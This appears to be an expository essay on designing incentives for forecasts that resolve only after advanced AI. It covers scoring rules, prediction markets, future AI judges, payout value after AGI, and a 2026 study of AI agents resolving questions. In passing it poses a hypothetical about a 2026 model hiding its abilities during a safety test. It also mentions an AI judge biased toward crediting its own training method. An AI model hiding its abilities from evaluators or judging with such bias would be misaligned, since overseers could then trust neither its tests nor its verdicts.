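# Forecasting outcomes that resolve only after advanced AI arrives: elicitation and incentive design

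## Forecasts that cannot be checked until after advanced AI

Some forecasting questions about artificial intelligence have answers that nobody can confirm until advanced AI exists, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. These are deferred questions. Their resolution, which is the decision about the right answer under rules written in advance, has to wait until after advanced AI arrives. People who want forecasts usually reward accuracy with money, points or reputation, so that forecasters have a reason to report what they believe. Economists call this elicitation. The usual methods were developed for weather, elections and economic figures, where the answer comes on a known date and the world has changed little since the forecast. Deferred questions have no known resolution date, and the world will be much different by the time they resolve.

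A foundation that funds work on AI safety might want to know whether AI systems can successfully do the research that makes later, stronger systems safe. It asks forecasters whether, ten years after advanced AI arrives, a panel of experts will judge that this method was a main reason things went well, and it promises up to $10,000 for an accurate forecast. A researcher who knows the field thinks the chance is 30 percent. If the method fails badly, there may be no panel, and the researcher may be dead. If it succeeds, the researcher may live in an economy so rich that $10,000 hardly matters. The payment might be fifteen or fifty years away, and until then nothing will show whether 30 percent was a reasonable estimate. The researcher may well answer honestly anyway, out of interest or professional pride, but the $10,000 adds little incentive to do so.

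Manifold already has a play-money market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for advanced AI) turned out well, if it does. The market is open until 2200. Traders have put 13 percent on the plan of having AI do the safety research, and 17 percent on something close to existing training methods simply working. An outcome counts as "okay" if people now living escape death and other awful fates, and if the future reaches at least 20 percent of the best value it could have had, a percentage nobody alive can measure.

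### Four kinds of deferred question

**Timing questions** concern when advanced AI will arrive. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) distinguishes scheduled events, such as next quarter's economic growth, from events that can happen at any moment, such as wars, volcanic eruptions and technological breakthroughs. The arrival of advanced AI is the second kind of event, but it is less clearly defined than an eruption. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI", so two people with the same beliefs about the technology can honestly give different dates.

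**Survival questions** concern whether humanity survives advanced AI. On Metaculus, a site where users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 142 forecasters, who together put the chance at 2 percent. The site lists 1 January 2036 as the resolution date, which the question can meet only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. An older question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), has about 1,800 forecasters and stands at 1 percent. Taken at face value, the two numbers are consistent only if AGI has at most an even chance of arriving by 2095, because extinction within five years of an earlier AGI would also be extinction before 2100. Different people answered the two questions, and rounding may account for part of the gap, but nobody loses anything by leaving the gap unresolved.

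**Aftermath questions** ask what the world is like once advanced AI has arrived. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 of them, on topics such as who holds power. Most are conditional questions, which count only if a stated condition holds, in this case that AGI has not caused human extinction. One question in the series, from will_aldred (2024), asks how satisfied people will be with their lives. On a companion question about humanity's energy consumption, forecasters gave a central estimate of 422,000 terawatt-hours, with a fourfold range from 243,000 to 967,000.

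With **present-day puzzles**, by contrast, the facts may already exist, but no judge is yet good enough to weigh them. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* has traders predict which estimate of the danger from AI experts in 2100 will consider right for someone in 2023 to have held. One commenter objected that hindsight will bias the result, and another that everyone who answers the poll will necessarily have survived. Questions of cause and effect are also present-day puzzles. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that policy-makers rarely get evidence about the decision they did not take, and waiting does not supply it. One proposal is to leave such puzzles to judges assisted by AGI. The foundation's question about its safety method is partly a forecast of the world in ten years and partly a causal puzzle for the panel.

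### How forecasters ordinarily earn their rewards

The oldest of the usual methods pays each forecaster according to a scoring formula. The Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

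Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is never negative and equals zero only when q equals p. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by reporting their true belief, and any other report raises the expected score by the square of its distance from that belief. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70 percent, 0.25 from reporting 90 percent, and 0.30 from reporting 100 percent.

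Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain gap between forecast and outcome. The same forecaster would then expect a score of 0.42 from honestly reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 from claiming certainty, and so would claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same fault in a linear score for continuous quantities, where it pushes people to overstate whatever they think most likely.

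To turn the score into money, a sponsor can pay $100 minus 100 times the Brier score. Honest reporting is then the best strategy for anyone who cares only about the average payment. But the incentive is weak for probabilities near 0 or 1. A person who believes an event has a 2 percent chance but reports zero loses an average of four cents (0.0004 in expected score). For very unlikely disasters, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer a logarithmic score, because it gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens.

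In a **prediction market**, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 60 cents, someone who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to make ten cents per contract by buying, and someone who believes it is 50 percent expects to make ten cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody with money left to trade expects to profit by moving it further. People read the price as a probability, although it gives more weight to traders who bet more.

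On an obscure question, a trader may find no one to trade with. An **automated market maker** solves this problem. It is a program that always quotes a price, backed by a sponsor who covers its losses. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a common design that caps the sponsor's loss. Each new trader replaces the current forecast and receives the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's. Suppose the price is 50 percent and a trader moves it to 70. On the $100 scale, the trader gains $16 if the event happens (the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09) and loses $24 if it does not. This is the same as paying $24 for 40 contracts, at an average of 60 cents each. A trader who believes the probability is 70 percent expects to make $4. Since nobody can change the old forecast's score, the proof above still holds, and the best single trade is to move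 the price to one's true belief.

**Tournaments** pool many questions and give prizes to the people with the best total scores. In early 2025 Metaculus was advertising one contest with a $10,000 prize pool and another with $25,000. Such prizes can undermine the incentive for honest forecasting that the score creates. If ten contestants all believe that an event is 70 percent likely, and all say so on a single question, each can expect a tenth of the prize. A contestant who instead says 71 percent wins outright if the event happens, and so has a 70 percent chance of taking the whole prize. Having many questions weakens this temptation but doesn't remove it. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) addresses the problem by awarding the single prize through a lottery, so that forecasters aim to raise their probability of selection. Prizes for deferred questions are scarce. Metaculus'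 *AGI Outcomes* (2023), a series of 56 questions on the century ahead, has a prize pool of $0.

### What these methods take for granted

All of these arrangements assume that the question resolves, that the payout comes soon and is worth the same whatever the answer, and that forecasters can learn from feedback.

Someone has to be able to resolve the forecast. The creator of a Manifold market on human extinction told traders that a world without people should count as a YES, but could not promise that anyone would be able to enter that resolution. In the market about experts in 2100, a trader asked what would happen if the creator had died by then. The answer was that whoever is in charge should repeat the planned exercise as closely as possible.

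A small chance of resolution does not by itself give forecasters a reason to lie. Lehmann notes that it multiplies the expected reward by a constant, and a proper scoring rule times a constant is still proper. But it does reduce the reward for effort. Suppose a day of research would move a forecaster from 50 percent to a well-founded 70 percent. On the $100 scale, that research is worth $4 in expected score if the question is certain to resolve, but only 40 cents if the chance is one in ten, so the forecaster stays honest but skips the research. Survival questions have a worse problem, because their chance of resolution depends on the answer.

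Incentives are also distorted when the outcome affects whether a forecaster gets paid or how much the money is worth to them. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter and will pay only after the quarter ends. The adviser won't be paid if the firm goes bankrupt, so they do best to report zero whatever the real probability. *Hurdles of using forecasting* observes that if the question is whether AI will bring unimaginable riches, the reward favours "no", because the winnings matter less in a world where the answer is "yes".

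A Metaculus user half-jokingly recommended giving extinction by 2100 the lowest possible probability, because no one would be left to care if the answer was wrong. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another commenter replied that the user would almost certainly be dead by 2100 anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh any gain from the trick. That reply is fair for 2100, but the commenter conceded that the trick may work to some extent on questions with a shorter horizon. People who expect advanced AI within a few years face that shorter horizon.

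If every answer pays out on the same distant date, impatience only shrinks the reward. For a timing question, however, the payment date depends on the answer. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of a volcanologist forecasting a giant eruption. Correctly predicting an early eruption earns credit soon, but a correct forecast of twenty quiet years earns credit only when they are over. The volcanologist therefore has a reason to overstate the chance of an early eruption, as does someone forecasting the arrival of AGI. In a market, the trader must also pay at the start and wait, as with the $24 in the example above.

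A scoring rule can train forecasters only if they get feedback. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, notes that experts can use their scores to find ways of improving later forecasts. Deferred questions provide little feedback, and that little can mislead. *Hurdles of using forecasting* considers a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, the odds are about two in three that twenty years pass without one, and a forecaster who always said zero would then have a better record than one who correctly said 2 percent.

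Sponsors therefore recruit their experts from elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", whose records of accuracy came from short-range questions. It is uncertain whether such skill carries over to long-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in earlier work that expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A 2023 study reported a much better result, an average Brier score of 0.07 at a range of 25 years, but it covered slow-moving political variables, for which predicting little change works well. That approach may not work for advanced AI.

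## Letting a more capable future judge the answers

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, saw an advantage in waiting for advanced AI and proposed a tournament or prediction market in which people forecast now and the organisers judge most of the questions shortly after AGI arrives. Gooen also suggested a side forecast on whether the idea would look obviously terrible by 2025.

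Much of the cost of a forecasting tournament goes into writing precise resolution criteria and applying them. Gooen expected judging to be cheaper and possibly far more accurate in a world with AGI. A sponsor could therefore ask a hard question in fairly plain language today and leave most of the work of resolving it for later.

The plan depends on contracts made before AGI staying valid afterwards. Gooen put the chance that legal contracts would survive for more than two years, as people experience them, at over 20 percent. Gooen also suggested that the questions might count only if AGI arrives within 30 years. This limit changes what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose a researcher gives a safety method a 30 percent chance of working if AGI arrives within 30 years and 60 percent if it arrives later. The tournament rewards a report of 30 percent, and the sponsor learns nothing about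 the later case.

One commenter saw little new in this, because any long-running market becomes a post-AGI market once AGI arrives. That is true of questions with clear answers. Gooen's version differs because it ties resolution to an event instead of a date and accepts questions that no present-day judge could settle. The same commenter pointed out that organisers could not give more weight to accurate forecasters, because nobody would have a score until AGI came. Including some questions that resolve early would help, if skill on those questions carries over to the later ones.

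### From the trigger to the final ruling

Judging starts when AI crosses a threshold that the organisers must define in advance, and their definition can move the start by years. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Critics consider both questions badly designed. The tasks are short, so an AI could pass every one and still be unable to replace most office workers. Forecasters may also be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the written criteria.

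A Manifold market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses a numerical score instead. The score averages an AI system's results on ten equally weighted mental abilities, measured against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 58 percent. For this market, AGI arrives with the first commercially available system to score above 95 percent, as judged by the definition's authors or a credible third party. They must announce the score within six months of the system's release. The market uses AGI's arrival as a cut-off for other events, but a tournament could use the same test to decide when to start judging. Although the test is precise, it would exclude a system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on the tenth, which gets exactly 95 percent, as well as a far stronger system that nobody scores in time.

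When money is at stake, forecasters who expect to lose have a reason to argue that AGI has not arrived. Near the end of the 30 years, winning that argument would cancel the questions. Organisers can limit these disputes by naming a body that must declare by a fixed date whether AGI has arrived, but forecasters then have to guess its decision.

Somebody also has to hold the prize money, which Gooen suggested putting into ordinary investments in the meantime. A contract can remain valid after the organisation that owes the money has gone. If there is a 20 percent chance that contracts survive and, when they do, a 70 percent chance that the fund's holder still exists and pays, the chance of payment is 14 percent. The expected reward for careful research shrinks in the same proportion, even if the money keeps its value. The holder should have no claim on money left over from cancelled questions,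 or it will profit from every cancellation.

Gooen thought it might matter little whether an AGI evaluates the questions or a group of people does so with an AGI's help. The difference has practical importance for forecasters today, because they can look up the people but not the AGI. One precedent for a human panel is the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, launched as a trial, a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI whose judgment was meant to make more questions usable. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) words many of its questions for a "resolution council" willing to give a subjective verdict. It also describes the line between questions fit for a tournament and questions that nobody can resolve with reasonable effort as fairly arbitrary.

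A future judge may be very capable and still answer a different question from the one people forecast. Gooen also worried that authorities after AGI might differ so much from people now that their answers would seem arcane and useless. For example, people might forecast whether most adults will have a job ten years after AGI. If nobody needs wages by then, "job" may have come to include looking after a friend or keeping a garden. A judge who answered "yes" on that basis would make no factual mistake but would mislead a sponsor who wanted to know about paid employment.

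One remedy is to fix the method of judging now. In *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, from June 2024, Gooen suggests that standardised, portable AI processes could resolve subjective questions. Organisers could publish such a process with the question, so that forecasters could try it out before forecasting. The process would keep interpreting the words as it did on the day of publication, but it would also become no more intelligent, which gives up much of the benefit of waiting. Organisers could perhaps have a future AI gather the facts and an archived one decide what the question meant.

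Neither arrangement deals with a judge who has a stake in the answer. If a foundation asks whether its safety method was a main reason things went well, the best available judge may be an AI that was trained with that method and is owned by a company that would like the credit. Using judges from several developers would help if several independent developers still exist.

The organisers must also tell the judge how to read the question. David Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this problem with accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles such as good faith and accurate representation. A company that ends its financial year on 18 December to leave out a large loss on the 23rd plainly violates those principles, but it breaks a detailed rule only if someone thought to write one about the date. Rules suit situations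 where people don't trust the decision-maker or need to predict the decision.

Forecasters generally want clear rules, while the people who use the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. Manheim gives the example of a question that is meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020 but ends up forecasting how fast countries could roll out tests. Manheim would therefore let the question's intent settle ambiguous wording, but not override clear wording. Readers objected that wording clear to its author may be unclear to someone else, and that flexible judging works only in small, like-minded groups. One reader had lost much of their trust in the betting site Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a US election market.

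Manheim agreed that ambiguity causes problems, but thought that relying heavily on rules written in advance was especially mistaken for long-term questions. That seems right for deferred questions. A rule that names a statistical agency or a website is of little use once the agency or website is gone, and nobody can list everything that might replace it. However, judging by principles requires forecasters to trust the judge, and they know almost nothing about a judge who does not exist yet. A question writer can reduce this problem by stating the purpose of the question and adding several invented cases with the verdict each should receive.

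Even clear terms do not prevent disputes. After the 2020 US presidential election, prediction markets resolved in Biden's favour once major news outlets had called the race, as their written terms specified. People who believed Trump still had a chance thought this was wrong, and the markets opened new questions on whether he would still be president by February 2021. Manheim advises choosing the final decision-maker beforehand. A deferred question also needs a line of successors to that decision-maker and a single judging date. Without that date, the losing side could ask for a new hearing every time a more intelligent AI came out.

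### Predicting what a smarter judge will say

Another objection to Gooen's scheme was that participants would be forecasting the opinion of something more intelligent than themselves, rather than the world, and that opinion might be only a probability. Gooen agreed that this was an issue but was unsure how large it was.

Suppose the judge gives a probability J, and the organisers score a forecast q as if the answer were "yes" with probability J. The Brier score is then J(1 − q)² + (1 − J)q². The forecaster's best report is their expected value of J, by the same proof as for ordinary events, with this expected value replacing the probability of the event. Depending on the judge, it may or may not equal the forecaster's own probability for the event.

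Whether an AI model released in 2026 hid some of its abilities during a safety test is a question with a true answer, and later researchers may have much better tools for finding it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 30 percent and thinks the future judge is equally likely to end up at 10 percent or 50 percent. The average is 30 percent, so the forecaster should report 30 percent. A forecaster's own probability should equal the average they expect from the judge whenever the judge knows everything they know, reasons correctly and understands the question in the same way. They can therefore report their own probability without working out how the judge will reason. A forecaster who expects such a judge to average 50 percent already has a reason to move to 50 percent.

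Now go back to the foundation's safety method, with an AI trained by that method as the judge. A forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that the method was a main reason for success. They expect the judge to say "yes" 98 percent of the time if that is true, and 40 percent of the time if it is false. The chance of a "yes" verdict is

0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.574.

A forecaster who wants the prize reports 57 percent. That is an honest forecast of the verdict, but the foundation will read the number as the forecaster's confidence in its method.

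Random mistakes are less harmful because the sponsor can correct for them. If the judge gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time in either direction, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance should report 32 percent. One who thinks it has a 2 percent chance should report 6.8 percent, more than three times as much, so judging errors matter most for unlikely disasters. A sponsor who knows the error rate e can recover the original belief from the report r by calculating (r − e)/(1 − 2e).

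All of these calculations use the judging that forecasters expect, since the real judging happens long after they answer. Gooen concluded that what forecasters think of the evaluation matters more than how it eventually happens. They will give honest forecasts to a mediocre judge they all trust, but distorted ones to a flawless judge they all expect to be biased. Forecasters may also disagree about the judge. If two people both believe 30 percent, but only one expects the bias in the example above, their reports average about 44 percent, and nobody can tell from that average that they agree about the method.

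A commenter replied that people need real feedback to become good forecasters, and a judge they merely believe in cannot provide it. The commenter is right about skill, but Gooen's point is about motivation. Even then, a sponsor can't count on belief alone for long, because serious participants will ask who has the money and how the judge performed on test cases, and a sponsor with no real plan will have trouble answering.

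In a small experiment, participants forecast what a researcher named Elizabeth would conclude about ten historical claims, eight of which the organisers chose at random for her to evaluate. She read a summary of the participants' comments, with mentions of their probabilities removed, and spent six hours on the eight claims. She answered with probability ranges for what she would believe after a possible further round of evaluation. She could then look at the forecasts and change her mind, but she didn't change it on any claim. This slightly eases the worry that judges will copy the crowd, though one judge and eight claims provide little evidence. Because Elizabeth read the summary, participants could use their comments to persuade her as well as predict her conclusions. A post-AGI judge who reads old forum discussions would be open to the same influence.

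The first part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, which makes the case for the project, suggests that junior researchers could use such a system to show they can predict senior researchers' conclusions. It acknowledges that the system might produce no new ideas. However, forecasters may have much less in common with a judge after AGI than junior researchers have with senior ones, who share their language and training.

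### How well AI systems resolve questions now

Organisers can already use AI to judge ordinary questions cheaply, without waiting for AGI. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. AI agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. After filtering and removing duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

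The questions concerned events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the system resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave a verdict on each question. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors in the system's answers. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. About 71 percent of the questions resolved "no", so a resolver that always answered "no" would have been wrong nearly 30 percent of the time. Newer models would probably make fewer errors.

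The saving is considerable, because the human needed an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, or about 325 hours for the whole set. Gooen's argument from cost is therefore much weaker for questions of this kind, since a sponsor can have them judged cheaply as soon as the events are over. The argument from better judgment still applies to questions that present-day judges cannot settle.

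Two of the four errors were wrong answers. In the other two, the system answered questions that the human thought should be cancelled, and it caught only one of the three such questions among the 100. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, and they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. These habits are worrying for deferred questions, because a judge will often have to recognize that the wording no longer fits the world. FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues did the work, adds that agents have trouble proving that something did not happen, especially in obscure bureaucratic matters.

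All three questions that needed cancelling lacked the necessary data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. These questions were only about three months old. If one source in a hundred failed every three months, more than half would fail within twenty years. A single shutdown is too little evidence to estimate the real rate, but it shows why questions that depend on named sources become harder to resolve over time.

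Adding more AI judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only 0.7 percent of the time, but if all their mistakes are the same, the majority will be wrong 5 percent of the time, as often as a single judge. In the 2026 study, the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on about 100. Different instructions added some variety, but all three agents were reluctant to cancel.

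In January 2025, Gooen published an early exploration of using AI to resolve forecasting questions, under the username ozziegooen. In December 2025, Gooen proposed asking AI models for the same judgment many times to explore and reduce the variation in their answers. Repeated sampling can average out random variation, but it doesn't remove any bias that the samples share.

These results are stronger evidence about resolving questions than about writing them. Adler (2025), who writes forecasting questions for a living, doubted in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* that leading models could write solid ones. Bosse and colleagues got usable questions by discarding most of what their agents wrote. Even then, outside experts who looked at 149 of the remaining questions called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting and 8 percent ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

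The filtering also limits how far the accuracy figure applies to contested questions. A question entered the set only if an AI agent rated it "very certainly" resolvable by AI, so the study measured performance on questions selected for being easy to judge. An error rate of about 5 percent is good evidence that AI systems can find a published fact and compare it with written criteria. But deciding whether a safety method was a *main* reason for a good outcome requires weighing causes and choosing what "main" should mean. Two careful human experts could disagree about that even if they had every document, and then there would be no answer key for calculating an error rate.

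Organisers could instead test AI judges on old controversies that later evidence settled, giving them only the documents available before that evidence appeared. Ordinary training data usually includes the outcome, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the evidence appeared. The test would still cover only controversies that evidence could settle.

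## When winnings are worth less under one answer than another

Even when everyone trusts the judge, forecasters have a reason to misreport if the reward is worth more to them under one answer than the other. A short calculation gives the size of the distortion.

Let w₁ be the value of a dollar of winnings to the forecaster if the answer is yes, and w₀ its value if the answer is no. These are **outcome-dependent weights**. As before, the forecaster believes the probability is p, reports q and receives $100 minus 100 times the Brier score. Each answer now counts according to its weight, so the forecaster wants to minimise

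p·w₁(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·w₀q².

Dividing by p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀, which does not depend on the report, leaves r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², where

r = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

That is the expected score of a person who believes the probability is r, and the earlier proof shows that such a person does best by reporting r. The same argument applies to every strictly proper scoring rule, so switching to a logarithmic score does not help.

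The formula is simpler in odds, where the best report is the forecaster's believed odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. Suppose a forecaster believes yes is 50 percent likely, which is even odds. If money is worth a tenth as much to them under yes as under no, their best report is odds of 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. If money is worth nothing to them under yes, their best report is zero whatever they believe.

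| Belief | Best report if money under yes is worth twice as much as under no | Half as much | A tenth as much | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

The forecaster in the 9 percent example would give up about $9.20 in expected value by honestly reporting 50 percent, with dollars valued at what they are worth if the answer is no. By comparison, a day of careful research in the earlier example was worth only $4. If forecasters all have similar weights, adding more of them doesn't help, because their average will be wrong in the same direction.

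A prediction market has the same problem. Someone who buys a contract at price c gains 1 − c dollars if the answer is yes and loses c dollars if it is no. The purchase breaks even when p·w₁(1 − c) = (1 − p)·w₀c, and solving for c gives r again. A trader who thinks yes is 50 percent likely, but would value money a tenth as much if the answer were yes, will therefore sell at any price above about nine cents. This assumes that the trade is too small to change how much the trader values money, and that the trader would otherwise have kept the stake until the question resolved.

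Each weight is an average over everything that might happen under that answer. The researcher in the earlier example gives a foundation's safety method a 30 percent chance of being a main reason that things go well. Suppose they also see a 50 percent chance that things go well for other reasons and a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves nobody to pay. Money has the same value to them in both good cases. Their best report is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 percent, which is too high because the outcomes that make winnings worthless all fall under "no".

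### Equal and unequal chances of payment

The outcome-dependent weight for an answer is the chance of receiving the payment if that answer is correct, multiplied by the value of the money when it comes. If the chance of payment is the same under both answers, it cancels out of the formula and weakens only the incentive to work hard.

Lehmann gives the example of ten scientific studies whose results may or may not hold up when other researchers repeat them. A sponsor can get honest forecasts on all ten as long as there is some chance that at least one will be repeated, and the choice of study does not depend on whether its result would hold up. If researchers are twice as likely to repeat a study whose result will fail, a forecaster who believes a result has a 50 percent chance of holding up does best to report 33 percent.

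Lehmann's bankruptcy example, in which a firm can pay its adviser only if it survives, is the extreme case of unequal payment. Partial payment reduces the bias but leaves much of it. If the adviser believes the chance of bankruptcy is 20 percent and would recover a quarter of the fee from a bankrupt firm, the adviser does best by reporting about 6 percent. Lehmann adds that experts forecasting a catastrophic pandemic will care little about rewards that arrive after it.

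Metaculus has a question on whether Metaculus itself will exist in 2030. Forecasters were told in a note that 99 percent would earn the most points whatever the real probability, since a site that no longer exists cannot take points away, and were urged to predict in good faith. In November 2024 the forecast stood at 95 percent. Some users evidently forecast less than 99 percent, but they did not necessarily believe 95. People who believed 80 percent would also report about 95 if they cared five times as much about their score in a world where the site survives as in one where it doesn't.

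Such appeals to good faith may work, but they are fragile. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one commenter worried that talking about the point-maximising strategy would teach it to people who had not thought of it, or convince them that others were already using it. The commenter wanted users to see the strategy as breaking a shared norm, and to feel bad about using it on questions whose answers have social value.

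A simple model shows when a norm like this can hold. Suppose a forecaster on an extinction question gets satisfaction now from giving an accurate answer, and this satisfaction counts equally whether or not humanity survives. The prize counts only if humanity survives. If the two motives are equally strong, money and satisfaction together are worth half as much under extinction as under survival, and a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 10 percent reports 5 percent. If the sponsor makes the prize nine times as large, the report falls to 1 percent. A bigger prize therefore makes the forecast worse. It also gives the forecaster no extra reason to do research, because reporting zero earns the full prize if humanity survives.

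The Metaculus forecast of a 2 percent chance of extinction within five years of AGI doesn't by itself show that users believe 2 percent. If being right mattered only a fifth as much to them under extinction as otherwise, that forecast would correspond to a real belief of about 9 percent. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it may well be close to one.

### Does a useless payout work like a tax?

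In the discussion of Gooen's proposal to judge forecasts after AGI, a commenter argued that it makes no difference why a payout might be worthless, whether because the organisers never resolve the question, the forecaster is dead, or money has lost its use. In each case, an x percent chance that the winnings are useless would reduce the reward for effort spent on better predictions by roughly x percent.

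Gooen thought that death and useless money were different, because they also reduce the value of whatever the forecaster would otherwise have kept. In Gooen's example, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies in one week, and an investment costs $50 now and pays $70 in two weeks. On the simple tax view, the payout is worth half of $70, or $35, so the investor loses $15 on average. (Gooen wrote $5, apparently a slip.) But someone who would not have spent the $50 within the week loses nothing by investing it if everyone dies and gains $20 if everyone lives, so they should accept.

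The answer can change if the investor would otherwise have spent part of the $50 on things they enjoy during that week. Each dollar spent that week is worth a full dollar, while a dollar saved for later is worth only 50 cents on average, because half the time nobody is alive to use it. If the investor would have spent $20 and saved $30, the investment costs them $20 + $15 = $35, exactly what the payout is worth. If they would have spent more than $20, they should refuse.

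So the tax applies to spending given up now, but not to savings the person would have held anyway. It also applies to time, because a day of research takes a day of the forecaster's life whether or not anyone survives to pay for it, and a 50 percent chance of death halves the expected reward. The commenter was right about investment in better predictions, which was the subject of the comment, and Gooen was right about money staked from savings. Gooen also conceded that the percentage still matters when what the forecaster gives up is time.

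The tax applies to nearly everything forecasters put into a tournament without stakes, because they contribute almost nothing except time. This complicates one of Gooen's reasons for being more confident in small groups of skilled forecasters than in markets, which was that the forecasters would not have to place explicit bets.

The amount someone would have saved can also change with their beliefs. A person who becomes convinced that everyone has a 50 percent chance of dying within ten years may stop saving for old age and take long holidays instead. They then have a use for their formerly idle savings before the payout, so the tax argument applies to that money after all.

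In Gooen's example, the danger is unrelated to the forecasting question. The payout is equally likely to be useless under either answer, so a forecaster who takes part still has no reason to lie. If the question were whether everyone will die that week, the payout would be useless only if the answer were "yes", so the forecaster's best report would be a probability of zero.

### What money might be worth after advanced AI

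Money is worth nothing to the forecaster if humanity goes extinct. Leaving the prize to children or a charity does not help, because they would be gone too.

If advanced AI brings abundance that everyone shares, winnings might be worth little. One reader of Gooen's proposal thought that people would live in paradise whether or not they had money before, and that even if the economy kept roughly its present form, pocket change might buy an extremely long life of luxury. Some goods, such as old works of art or land in a particular place, would remain scarce, and a forecaster who cares about those might still want the prize.

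Abundance reduces the value of winnings because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Under a common assumption, each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. A forecaster who expects to be ten times as rich under yes then values a dollar won under yes a tenth as much as a dollar won under no, and a belief of 50 percent becomes the 9 percent report in the table.

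The sponsor can partly correct for this by paying in shares of an investment fund. Suppose both the fund and the forecaster's own wealth would be ten times as large under yes as under no. A share is then worth ten times as many dollars under yes, but each dollar matters a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel and the forecaster can report honestly. Putting the prize money into ordinary investments, as Gooen suggests, could therefore reduce the bias as well as preserve the prize. The correction is exact only if the forecaster's wealth moves with the fund and the doubling assumption holds, and it does not reduce the bias caused by the possibility of extinction.

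Property rights might instead last, and money might become more important than it is now. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, argues that once AI can do all the work, nobody will be able to get rich through talent or by starting a business. Everyone will have equally good investment advice and earn about the same return, so people will roughly keep the share of wealth they had when AI took over the work. Money could also buy more, because an owner of capital could run any number of copies of an expert AI instead of having to find and persuade a rare human expert. Someone who expects this would see a prize won before AGI as one of their last chances to increase their share of wealth.

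The blogger Scott Alexander replied to that essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons why today's differences in wealth might not last. One is that AI might kill everyone, and another is that a benevolent superintelligence might gradually even out wealth, though Alexander doubted that companies or governments would give up control to one. He thought it pretty likely that voters would tax great fortunes once the economy no longer needed wealthy investors. People might also run out of things worth buying, or move into virtual worlds where even a basic income would buy almost anything.

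A prize would still be worth something under some of these possibilities. Alexander also imagines returns of about a thousandfold a year just after AI takes off. Someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while friends who saved nothing would still have only their basic income. A $10,000 prize invested at the same rate would become $10 million. Its value to the winner would depend on taxes and on what is still for sale.

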